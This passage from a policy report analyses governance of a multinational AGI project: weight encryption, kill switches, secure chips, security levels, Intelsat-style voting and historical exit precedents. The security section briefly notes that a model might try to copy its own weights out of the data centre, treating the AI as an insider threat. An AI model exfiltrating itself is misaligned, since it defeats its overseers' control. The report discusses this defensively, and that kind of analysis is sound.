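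The United States might therefore demand a veto over the key as well. The project could encrypt the weights twice, once with a key that only the United States holds and once with a key that any five of the other eight members can recover. Neither side could then open a stored copy alone. But the United States could block access to every stored copy by withholding its key, so the allies would lose much of their protection against another cut-off.

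A compromise might let six founders proceed without the United States, but only in an emergency and only to run the model at the project's own sites. Secret sharing could not enforce those conditions, because it controls who must agree to unlock the weights but not what they do afterwards. The founders would have to rely on the treaty, or on chips designed not to run the model anywhere else.

### Why splitting does not protect a running model

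To run a model, chips need its weights in readable form in their memory. The known methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a frontier model. Training makes the problem worse because the weights change every few seconds, too often for nine governments to approve each new version.

Secret sharing therefore protects backups, retired models and finished models awaiting release, but not a model in use, which may have many copies. At 35 H100 chips per copy, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could hold about 40,000 copies of a model like K3.

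A host state could seize the weights by sending police into the data centre or ordering the operator's staff to hand them over. Since MacAskill would put half of the chips in the United States and half in other founding countries, several governments might have this opportunity. The United States could make the most use of a seized model, because it could run it on a large scale in American companies' data centres. New Zealand would get much less from a stolen copy, although it could sell or publish it.

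### What kill switches and secure chips could add

MacAskill's other safeguard against an American takeover is a set of kill switches that the founders would share. The crudest kind would cut the electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup supplies, which outsiders could verify by measuring its power use or perhaps by thermal imaging. This works only while the host cooperates, because a host that had seized the building could reconnect the power.

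A stronger switch would be built into the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each responsible for a simple but essential operation. A circuit would generate a random number and send it to an outside authority, which would return a licence valid for that number. Without a recent licence, the circuit would stop performing its operation and the chip's results would be wrong. The design works by withholding licences because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has disconnected from the internet and shielded. If every licence needed a signature from all nine founders, any of them could shut down the chips by not signing.

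Such a switch would be good at preventing a host from training the next model in captured data centres, but much less effective at protecting a finished one. Even if licences expired every hour, the host would have time to copy the weights to chips without a switch. The switch would also let one founder halt the project by mistake, or threaten to halt it whenever it wanted a concession. Requiring three or four founders to act together would reduce that risk, but a host could then try to persuade enough of them to keep the chips running.

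#### Chips that hide the weights from their host

Secure hardware addresses the harder problem of protecting the weights while a model is running. Some chips already have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extending this protection with a tamper-proof enclosure around each AI chip and a second processor that enforces rules. The processor would encrypt the weights before they left the device, and could allow only certain other devices to decrypt them. If this worked against a government, a host that seized the data centre would be unable to read the weights on its machines.

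Hardware protection for model weights is not yet reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that existing protection on AI chips does not cover work spread across many chips, although Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will support it. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's older protected areas by exploiting side effects such as timing. A host state's intelligence agency would be a more dangerous attacker because it could take chips apart in a laboratory for as long as it liked.

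The allies would also have to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia is an American company, and the US government might order it to build in a backdoor that bypasses the protection. Ansari describes proposals to use open-source designs for the second processor, so that anyone could inspect them. The allies would still need to check that the chips they received matched the published design.

#### Joint permission to train

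Chips could also require several governments to approve a training run before it starts. Belfield compares this to giving each participant a veto. The requirement would stop a host from secretly using the project's chips to train a model for itself, but it would not protect weights that already exist. Ansari found no prototype of such a mechanism. Designers still have to settle who would manage the cryptographic keys, how much delay the approvals would add, and what would happen if a government did not reply.

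The table gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026.

| Measure | What it could add | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the data centre | Evidence that a host is interfering | Ready to use |
| Protected areas on AI chips | A running model that its host cannot read | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chips | A way for other founders to stop captured chips | Needs research and development; shared control over remote shutdown is politically speculative |
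| Joint approval of training runs | No new model without the members' consent | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that meters computation, and that the hardware would take another four years to become widespread. Off-switches and secure enclosures would probably take about as long. A joint project could avoid most of the wait for widespread adoption by ordering protected chips for its own sites. But if development started in 2027, the first protected chips would arrive between mid-2028 and 2031, so the project would probably have to train its first models on ordinary chips.

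Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. That is a sensible standard for a treaty that limits training, because the other parties can respond to a violation. It is less useful for protecting weights, because the host could already have copied them by the time the allies discovered a broken seal.

### How well companies protect weights now

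A joint project would also have to protect its weights from outsiders. RAND's 2024 report, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, identifies 38 ways to attack them and defines five security levels, each corresponding to a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
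| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority |

A frontier model built by an alliance of democracies would be a top priority for Chinese and Russian intelligence, so it would need security level 5 (SL5). In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most of these laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4.

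Evidence from 2026 suggests frontier developers are still far from SL5. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is's reading of the company's own report, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of software flaws. Anthropic says no other frontier developer can stop these attackers either. Since RAND includes insiders at SL3, Anthropic may not fully meet even that level.

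Companies' security plans are more ambitious than their current defences. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Anthropic recommends the industry aim for SL4 and protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. Google DeepMind's framework calls for about SL4 once AI can do AI research with almost no human involvement, but AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plan credible.

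Some of Anthropic's existing safeguards would suit a joint project. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. At a limit of 100 megabits a second, copying a 2.8-terabyte model would take two and a half days, long enough for someone to notice. A joint project could require the two approvers to be of different nationalities. These rules would make it harder for one member's staff to copy the weights secretly, but a host that openly took over the building could ignore them.

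SL5 would require much more. Thiergart expects it to involve disconnecting some systems from outside networks and making them radically simpler, and thinks companies would need the government's help. She also wants security staff to treat the AI as a possible insider threat, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the data centre. The project could plan for SL5 from the start, which is easier than rebuilding a company's existing systems. But every site would have to meet the same standard, and Anthropic warns in its report that it becomes more exposed as it adds computing providers with uneven security.

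### More custodians, more targets

Whether extra custodians make theft more likely depends on what each of them holds. If nine licensed bodies each held a usable copy, and each had an independent 2% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 17%.

If the nine instead held shares of a key, a thief would need six of them. At the same 2% risk per share, the chance of losing six in one year would be about one in 200 million. The true risk would be much higher, because founders might use similar equipment and one software flaw could expose several shares at once. Still, spreading shares makes a stored model harder to seize or steal, whereas spreading usable copies limits the damage from a seizure but makes theft easier.

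A project might therefore keep split keys for its backups and run the model at only two sites, one in the United States and one in another founding country. By the same arithmetic, the annual risk of theft would be about 4%. Neither host could cut off the other members by closing its site. The second site would need enough chips to serve all members in an emergency, and MacAskill's equal division of compute would make that possible.

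Working with outside partners can expose a model to unauthorized use even if the weights never move. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at outside data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and use models without authorization, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. A joint project with ministries, universities and companies in nine countries would have far more such partners to supervise.

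### Spies, staff and methods

American officials who oppose a joint project can cite Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, came with the British team, and the Americans had relied on British assurances about him. Members of an AI project would also have to trust one another's vetting, and a mistake by any of them could expose the others.

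The Fuchs case is weaker evidence for keeping allies out than it first appears, because, as Belfield points out, several of the Soviet Union's other atomic spies were Americans, including the Rosenbergs. An American AI project also could not easily avoid employing foreigners. Thiergart says that a very high proportion of technical staff at US laboratories are not citizens, and that the companies cannot replace some of them. Excluding allied governments would remove some routes for spies, but many of the same foreign researchers would still work on the project.

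Belfield expects strict vetting and workplace rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. He describes government facilities where staff work in windowless rooms without their own phones, need permission to attend foreign conferences and answer questions about their finances and private lives. Some facilities admit only citizens of one country, which would make no sense in a joint project. Members would have to recognise one another's security clearances, or set up a common system that could clear people faster than the American one, which Thiergart considers too slow for the AI industry.

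The knowledge of how to train a model is even harder to guard than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways to steal it. An important training method may fit in a few lines of code, and a spy can learn some methods from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The report's main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know a complete method. To guard against the most capable states, a laboratory might also need to work in isolated buildings and restrict travel, remote work and communication.

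Members would find this remedy hard to accept. A government that pays for a project will want its own researchers to understand the model, if only to check that the host has not altered it. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation common in secret American programmes would slow AI companies too much. The project could give a few inspectors from each country wide access and keep most other staff to their own part of the work. But foreign intelligence services would want to recruit those inspectors most.

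Because methods and staff matter so much, locking up the weights would constrain the United States less than its allies. If the other founders withheld their key shares, an American contractor could train a similar model, since it would still have its engineers, training data and access to chips. The allies could keep using the model if they unlocked the weights without the Americans, but they would struggle to build the next one without their own engineers who knew how it was made.

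## Who would decide, and by what vote?

A member that holds a kill switch or part of a decryption key can stop the project, but it needs a say in the project's decisions to choose what the model does. The proposals range from no votes at all to votes in proportion to each member's funding.

### Which decisions matter most

MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published, requires a two-thirds vote for nine "major decisions". Four concern the model: what limits to put on the model specification, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to let a company sell it. The other five are about choosing a contractor, excluding a willing applicant, determining whether a non-member is in good standing, amending the treaty, and enforcement.

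Members could reverse some of these decisions more easily than others. The project could withdraw a deployed model, or replace a contractor if it accepted the loss of experience, but it could not take back published model weights. Admitting a member would also have lasting effects, because the new member's vote would count in every later decision.

All other decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. These include the size and timing of training runs, permission for large runs outside the project, and any change to the threshold above which developers need permission.

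MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly largely so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, but the allies could not outvote the United States to impose a pause. They would have more influence beforehand. The project would have to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, and adopting that policy would take two-thirds of the votes. If the policy turned out to be too weak, a founder's only way to stop a training run would be its kill switch.

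### Whom the model would serve

The model specification affects more people than any other decision on the list. It sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. During training, developers grade the model's answers against the specification and adjust the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. Commercial specifications usually put the developer's rules first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. A joint project would have to decide where governments fit in this ranking.

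If an American agency told the model to look for a way into a German telephone network, the specification would determine whether the model helped, refused or alerted the other members. Germany could face an attack by the model even if it had helped pay for the model, owned part of the project, hosted some of the project's chips and held a share of the key.

MacAskill's draft gives one example of a limit on the specification: the AI may not be loyal to just one country or individual. This would rule out a model that secretly worked for the host government, or one that helped a president or chief executive seize power. But a model loyal to all nine founders together would satisfy the rule, even if it helped them against the rest of the world.

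Loyalty to the project itself has a similar problem, because a model that obeyed every valid decision of the project would obey the United States on any question that needs only a simple majority. To prevent this, the specification would have to make the model refuse certain orders even from the project, or require proof of a two-thirds vote before carrying them out.

The members would vote only on limits to the specification, so somebody else, probably the contractor, would write the rest. The contractor would also train the model, which might not follow the specification if the training went badly or somebody tampered with it. Members would therefore need their own testers to check whether each model follows the specification before they vote to deploy it.

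### How the United States shared control of Intelsat

MacAskill bases his voting rule on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. It is the best evidence that the United States might accept such a rule. Intelsat grew out of the space race. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win, and one of their answers was a global satellite network.

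*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) points out that the United States could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone. It preferred a shared one because it wanted to win over developing countries, and because AT&T was planning a network that would mainly serve rich ones. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe.

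#### The interim rules of 1964

The first agreements on a global communications satellite system, signed in August 1964, gave members votes according to their expected use of the system. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the United States at 61%, Britain at 8.4%, and France and West Germany at 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

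COMSAT, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962, cast the American votes and also managed the system. Managing the system gave it influence beyond its votes, because it drew up the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose the contractors. Contracts above $500,000, however, needed the approval of the members' committee.

The United States originally held 61% of the votes and could win an ordinary vote alone. Decisions on fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the original threshold was 73.5%. The United States could block any of these decisions, because the other members had only 39% between them. But it needed some European support to pass one, because Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%.

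If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin required for some of these matters fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. The United States and its three non-European allies could then go ahead without Europe, and could even meet without it, because the quorum was also 8.5 points. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, but they all knew that Europe could be outvoted on these matters if they failed to agree.

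#### The settlement of 1973

The United States had obtained these terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in February 1969. The first head of the American delegation expected to finish in a single conference, but the talks took 27 months, the delegation's last head recalls in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). A package of compromises from Japan and Australia produced the breakthrough in 1970.

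Under the new rules, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors, however much it used the system. COMSAT gave up its role as manager by 1979. JAXA's *Article IX* set out two ways to pass a substantive decision. It needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. On a board of twenty, seventeen small users could therefore overrule the United States and two other governors. To be sure of blocking a decision, the United States now needed three other governors to join it.

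Washburn gives two reasons why COMSAT accepted the change. It expected other countries' use of the satellites to grow faster than America's, so its share would shrink anyway, and its managers recognised that an organisation with 69 members could not remain an American creation. But COMSAT's chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and had already won those.

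#### What kept the United States in

The United States stayed in Intelsat for almost three more decades while its weight fell. COMSAT's share was down to 23% by the mid-1980s, according to the Cato Institute's *great satellite shootout*, and was 22% in 1999, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005). For much of that time, Intelsat served the American aim of connecting developing countries to a Western network, and COMSAT earned a return on its investment.

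Membership also restricted the United States less than the treaty suggested. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required competing satellite systems. Intelsat's members passed a resolution against such systems across the Atlantic. Every country except the United States supported it, but American regulators licensed a competing system anyway. Washburn explains that the negotiators had agreed that Intelsat's findings on rival systems would only be recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them.

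Private satellites and fibre-optic cables then took much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War removed the political reason for supporting it. Intelsat's own management came to favour privatisation. The United States, which held about a fifth of the votes, sped up the change in 2000, when Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to privatise. The process began the following year.

#### Would it happen again?

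The United States has accepted both supermajority voting and a planned loss of control before, in Intelsat. But its share of the votes fell there because votes were allocated by use of the system, and other countries' use grew faster. MacAskill's plan would allocate votes by equity, so the United States would keep its 52% until the members negotiated a new treaty, within five years of AGI or by 2045.

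That may be the worst time to ask for concessions. In 1964 all sides expected America's technological lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing, and a country that hosts half the chips of the first AGI project may well expect its dominance to grow. Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that competition among international institutions explains how willing they are to make fundamental changes. A project with a monopoly would have no competition pushing it to change. Allied negotiators would be wise to accept the interim terms only if they would also accept them as permanent.

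Even the start of the five-year period might be disputed. Under the draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Appointing that committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could choose its members.

### What 52% of the votes would allow

MacAskill proposes that a major decision require both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any proposal, because the other shareholders would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% of the equity by size of economy, the four smallest could block the release of a model with only about 4% between them.

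The two-thirds vote could be harder to secure than the required support from founders. The nine founders would hold 67% of the equity, barely more than two-thirds, so if outside shareholders abstained or voted against a major decision, almost any founder could defeat it alone. If the eight founders other than the United States held equal shares, the United States and five of them would meet the requirement for founder support but have only 61.4% of the votes.

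This calculation assumes that two-thirds means two-thirds of all the project's equity. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and the draft leaves open whether their shares count towards the total. If those shares are excluded, the American share of the votes rises.

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes, in % of equity | US share of the votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
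| All shares, because governments buy the whole 23% on sale | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the free 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% on sale, because companies buy it | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States would hold two-thirds of the votes once 22% of the equity carried no votes. If countries in good standing could vote with their free shares, companies would have to buy nearly all of the 23% on sale for this to happen. But the draft treats influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the free shares of non-members would probably carry no votes. Companies would then need to buy only 12%. The last row would apply on the first day, before anyone outside the founding group had bought shares.

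The founders' condition would prevent the United States from deciding alone, since it would still need five other founders. But that condition appears only in MacAskill's explanation of the plan. The treaty text in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. If the project followed that text and ignored non-voting shares, the United States could choose the contractor, set the limits on the specification, release the weights and amend the treaty without any other country's consent.

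The omission would matter even if the project counted all the equity. The draft invites China to join, and if China bought the 23% on sale, it and the United States would together have 75% of the votes. They could then overrule all eight other founders on whom the model serves.

The omission is probably a mistake, since MacAskill offers the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. One sentence could add the missing condition, and another could either base the two-thirds threshold on all equity or cap any member's votes at 40%, as Intelsat eventually did. An American negotiator would have reason to resist both changes, because the United States would pay more than half the costs.

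#### Who classifies a decision

Since the United States can pass ordinary decisions alone, the members would also argue about which decisions are ordinary. A project that updates its model every few weeks might call each update routine maintenance, and after a year the members would have a very different model that they had never voted to deploy. Intelsat had a similar problem distinguishing procedural questions from substantive ones. Its chairman decided, and two-thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the decision. MacAskill's draft has no such procedure.

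Small founders might not get a seat on the proposed board, which would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight countries divided their stake by size of economy, New Zealand would fall well short of that threshold and the Netherlands would be close to it. Intelsat let small users combine their shares to elect a governor, and the project could copy that rule.

### Equal votes

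CERN gives each member state one vote, and an AI project could do the same. Each of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal would then have 11% of the votes, and any five could outvote the United States, which would be paying about 58% of the cost. This would protect small allies well, but the United States would almost certainly reject it.

Equal votes fit Leicht's coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia better, since no member would dominate its technology. The members would still have to decide whether the EU gets one vote or each of its states does. Canada and Australia could outvote the EU in the first case, but would have two votes out of 29 in the second.

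In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield compares three existing voting systems. The first is consensus, for which he cites the UN Security Council, although only its five permanent members can veto a decision. The second is one vote per state, as in the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third, used by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, gives every member some basic votes and more in proportion to its contributions. Belfield thinks any of them could lead to gridlock or leave the US government outvoted.

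### Consultation without votes

Belfield thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. The allies would keep what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and, if nothing else worked, withdraw.

Belfield argues that even this limited role would improve decisions. The Manhattan Project was secret from Congress and most of the US government, and nobody debated it in public. The people running a project that needs allied money have to explain it to several governments, and people who must present evidence to outsiders are less likely to take a reckless step on the word of one superior.

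The benefits of consultation depend on when the allies learn of a decision. A government that hears about a deployment on the day it happens has no chance to object. The founding agreement could make consultation more useful by setting a notice period and giving allied experts access to the test results before the decision.

The allies' threat to withdraw would be strongest before each new round of funding. Belfield's plan has a round for every generation of chips, so the allies could demand changes each time. Between rounds they would have less influence, because their money would already have been spent on data centres in the United States. They would also have no say over emergency decisions, such as whether to let the military use a new model in a crisis.

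### Envoys to a company

Leicht worries more about governments interfering than about their lacking influence. He proposes national envoys who would work in a structure entirely separate from the laboratory. Each participating country would appoint one of these "project czars", a politician or official of ministerial or similar rank who believes in the project. A team of policy specialists would support each envoy, modelled on the British taskforce that became the world's first AI safety institute.

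The envoys would handle all communication between the governments and the laboratory. They would warn the laboratory if it came close to violating something a government considered non-negotiable, and tell a government if its demands threatened to slow the work. Leicht thinks good envoys would make members less likely to leave and help contain a political backlash.

Leicht mentions voting rights for full members but does not say what they would vote on, or who would approve the specification or a release. If the laboratory's leaders did, about seven researchers would decide which government's instructions took priority. As owners, the governments could presumably replace those leaders, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement over one model. If the governments gave the approval themselves, their envoys would soon be negotiating over technical details, which Leicht wants to avoid.

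The separation makes more sense for research than for release. Ministers have little to contribute to the choice of a training method, and a laboratory that had to consult 29 envoys about its experiments would fall behind. But releasing a model that can break into computers affects the security of every member, and judging whether to release it takes no research talent once the test results are in. CFG's plan divides the work in roughly this way, with managers running daily operations and governments setting strategy.

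### Speed and restraint

A rule that makes it hard to act protects members from a reckless majority, but it also gives competitors time to catch up. Intelsat's 60-day wait before the voting threshold fell was short compared with the years it took to build satellites. But in early 2026 the best open-weight AI models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by about four months, so a single 60-day dispute could use up half of such a lead.

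Intelsat's later history partly supports the fear of delay. Katkin recounts that in 1998 its director general told Congress that reaching consensus among 143 parties and signatories took time, while competitors moved faster. A Clinton-era White House paper reported that many observers, including Intelsat itself, thought its rigid treaty structure was holding back its expansion into new markets. But nine founders can agree more quickly than 143 members. Intelsat had also already lost its near-monopoly by the time of these complaints. A project that still had a near-monopoly could tolerate slower decisions, at least until China caught up.

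MacAskill gives the United States control of ordinary decisions partly to keep them quick, and requires broad support only for the important ones. He could refine this by making it easier to stop something than to start it. For example, any three founders might be able to suspend a new model for 30 days, while publishing its weights might take eight of the nine founders. The kill switches already let each founder stop the project, but only by shutting down whole data centres. A vote to suspend one model would do less damage, so founders would be more likely to use it in time.

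Founders might also suspend models too often. A founder with a trade dispute could find two partners and suspend a model that hospitals in every member country relied on, much as the June order did. The agreement could limit each country to one suspension a year, or require the three countries to state a safety reason that independent testers would check.

Waiting can also add risk. If a joint project's members spent two months arguing over whether to deploy a model like Mythos 5, the software flaws it could have found would stay open to attackers, who might soon have a comparable model.

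## What happens when a member leaves or breaks the agreement?

Voting rules work only while members respect them. The leading state might take over a joint project, another government might win over a smaller member with a better offer, or a member's voters might elect a government that stops paying. Allied projects to build the atomic bomb, the F-35 fighter and a fusion reactor had similar problems.

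### What the proposals provide for

| Failure | MacAskill | Belfield | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state takes over | Kill switches; stored weights that no founder can decrypt alone | Possibly a licensed copy of the model in each member state | Leaves out the United States and spreads the project over several countries |
| A smaller member accepts an outside offer | No specific penalty | Members may withdraw | Members cannot reclaim most of their contribution or cash out their shares early |
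| A new government stops paying | No rule on missed payments | A separate decision to invest in each generation of chips | $80 billion to keep public support; a member that quits early loses what it paid |

MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give a year's notice. MacAskill has thought hard about the risk of an American takeover, but his draft would let the United States veto any penalty against itself, because enforcement requires two thirds of the votes and the United States would hold 52%. The members could prevent such a veto by barring a state accused of a breach from voting on its own case.

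Under MacAskill's draft, the United States needs the cooperation of five of the eight other founders to decrypt the weights. It could offer five of them separate deals on trade or defence, since the draft has no rule against this. If they accepted, the remaining three could not stop the decryption, and the five would not have to leave the project.

Leicht expects Washington to pressure his coalition through trade and security cooperation as well as AI. The project would be most vulnerable during the two years or so before it has a frontier model, when the alarm that started it has faded and voters see only the costs. He suggests that countries that join later could be required to contribute more, which would discourage them from waiting for an American offer first.

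### Britain and the American atomic project

In 1941 Britain was ahead in research on the atomic bomb. When Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed little interest, partly because they thought they had the better science. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how quickly Britain lost that lead. Within a year the Americans had begun the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's research was "a dwindling asset".

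By the time of the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, Britain needed the Americans more than they needed Britain. The text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), promised a full exchange of scientific research, but the two countries would exchange information on the design and operation of large plants only under case-by-case arrangements. Britain also let the US president set the terms on which it would share in any postwar commercial benefits. The agreement had no end date or exit terms.

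Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". But Roosevelt told nobody in his government about this promise. After he died, American officials had no authenticated copy, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed another promise, this time of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant more. Canada read the promise more broadly. In a letter of April 1946, the Canadian embassy pointed out that Canada had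 given the Americans full information on all its atomic work (State Department 1946).

The McMahon Act of August 1946 settled the dispute. Congress wrote it mainly to move the American atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission, and an early version allowed some scientific exchange with other countries. But news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the opponents of sharing. The final act restricted civilian as well as military information, and the maximum penalty for passing it on was death.

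#### What Britain kept

Britain still had its scientists' knowledge and a claim on uranium. A July 1946 arrangement gave it half of all newly available ore. It soon had far more than it could use while the American programme ran short, which gave the Americans a reason to negotiate. In January 1948 Britain accepted an arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore and replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to veto American use of the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, although Arneson admits that they shared less than Britain wanted.

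The British government had secretly decided a year earlier to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952, but the Americans did not resume close cooperation for almost six more years. They changed their minds partly because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made the United States feel vulnerable.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958) amended the law on 2 July to let the president share information needed to improve a country's weapon designs, but only if that country had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain met this condition and signed an agreement with the United States the next day, but it still could not receive complete weapons. When a member of parliament complained that Britain would have to duplicate their production, the prime minister answered that the agreement could only conform to the American act, according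 to UK Parliament's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*. The agreement is still in force, and Pollard (2025), in *USA*, a British minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that since November 2024 it no longer needs renewal every ten years.

The clearest lesson for an AI project is to share knowledge while the work is going on. Britain got the science during the war but only part of the engineering, and a promise to share the rest later was worth little once the Americans no longer needed British help. An ally whose engineers had taken part in every stage of training would be in a better position than one entitled to receive the methods when the project ended.

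The legal form of the promise also mattered. The wartime promises were secret agreements between leaders and did not bind Congress when it passed the McMahon Act, whereas the 1958 agreement was based on an act of Congress.

### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy about 100 aircraft. In 2019 it took delivery of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States considered the system a threat to the fighter's security and removed Turkey from the programme.

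Turkish companies were doing 6% to 7% of the F-35 programme's industrial work, according to *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the programme had to find new suppliers for 1,005 parts, and that 15 key parts were not yet being made fast enough. The Pentagon told the programme to stop placing orders in Turkey by March 2020 but let it accept deliveries until 2022. TurDef's *GAO*, quoting a later audit, puts the cost of replacing the Turkish suppliers at $108 million. Turkey lost billions of dollars in expected work.

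Turkey did not get its money back either. It had paid $1.4 billion, according to a column in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper close to the government. Semafor's *‘At a standstill’: Türkiye’s F-35 buy faces headwinds* (2026) reported that six jets Turkey had paid for were still in the United States in August 2026. The Pentagon bought eight others that Turkey had ordered and had them modified for the US Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

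Congress has since prohibited transferring any F-35 to Turkey while it has the S-400. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get the jets. But the State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed, and nobody had announced where the S-400s would go. Turkey wants its full original order on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*.

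The United States had a serious reason to act, because Turkey had brought in Russian equipment that might reveal the fighter's weaknesses. Still, Turkey's experience shows how little a member can recover when both its money and the product are in the leading state. An ally that prepaid for a model in an American data centre would run the same risk.

Turkey's role in producing the F-35 gave its companies nearly three more years of sales, but it did not keep Turkey in the programme. A supplier has more power if its customers cannot replace it. The F-35 programme replaced its Turkish suppliers fairly cheaply, whereas chipmakers have no other source for ASML's most advanced machines.

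### The United States and ITER

ITER is an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, which would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began designing it together in 1988, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. In 1998 the US Congress refused to keep funding the American share, and the United States left the following year.

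The remaining partners also worried about the cost. They reduced the reactor's planned fusion power from 1,500 megawatts to 500, which roughly halved the cost, and finished the new design in 2001. The United States returned to the talks in 2003. China and South Korea joined that year, and India joined in 2005.

ITER's seven members signed a treaty in 2006 with much stricter exit terms. No member could withdraw during the first ten years, and the European Union, as host, could not withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. But these terms did not guarantee payment on time. In December 2007, two months after the treaty took effect, the US Congress gave ITER about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for the year. The United States remained a member and later resumed larger payments.

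ITER survived the American exit because the partners had not yet started building and could wait. An AI project would have less time. If the United States left MacAskill's project and took its half of the compute, the others could still do a training run half as large. Because the largest runs grow fivefold a year, that alone would set them back about five months. They would fall further behind in the next round, because they would have lost the member that pays more than half the bill and probably the American contractor too.

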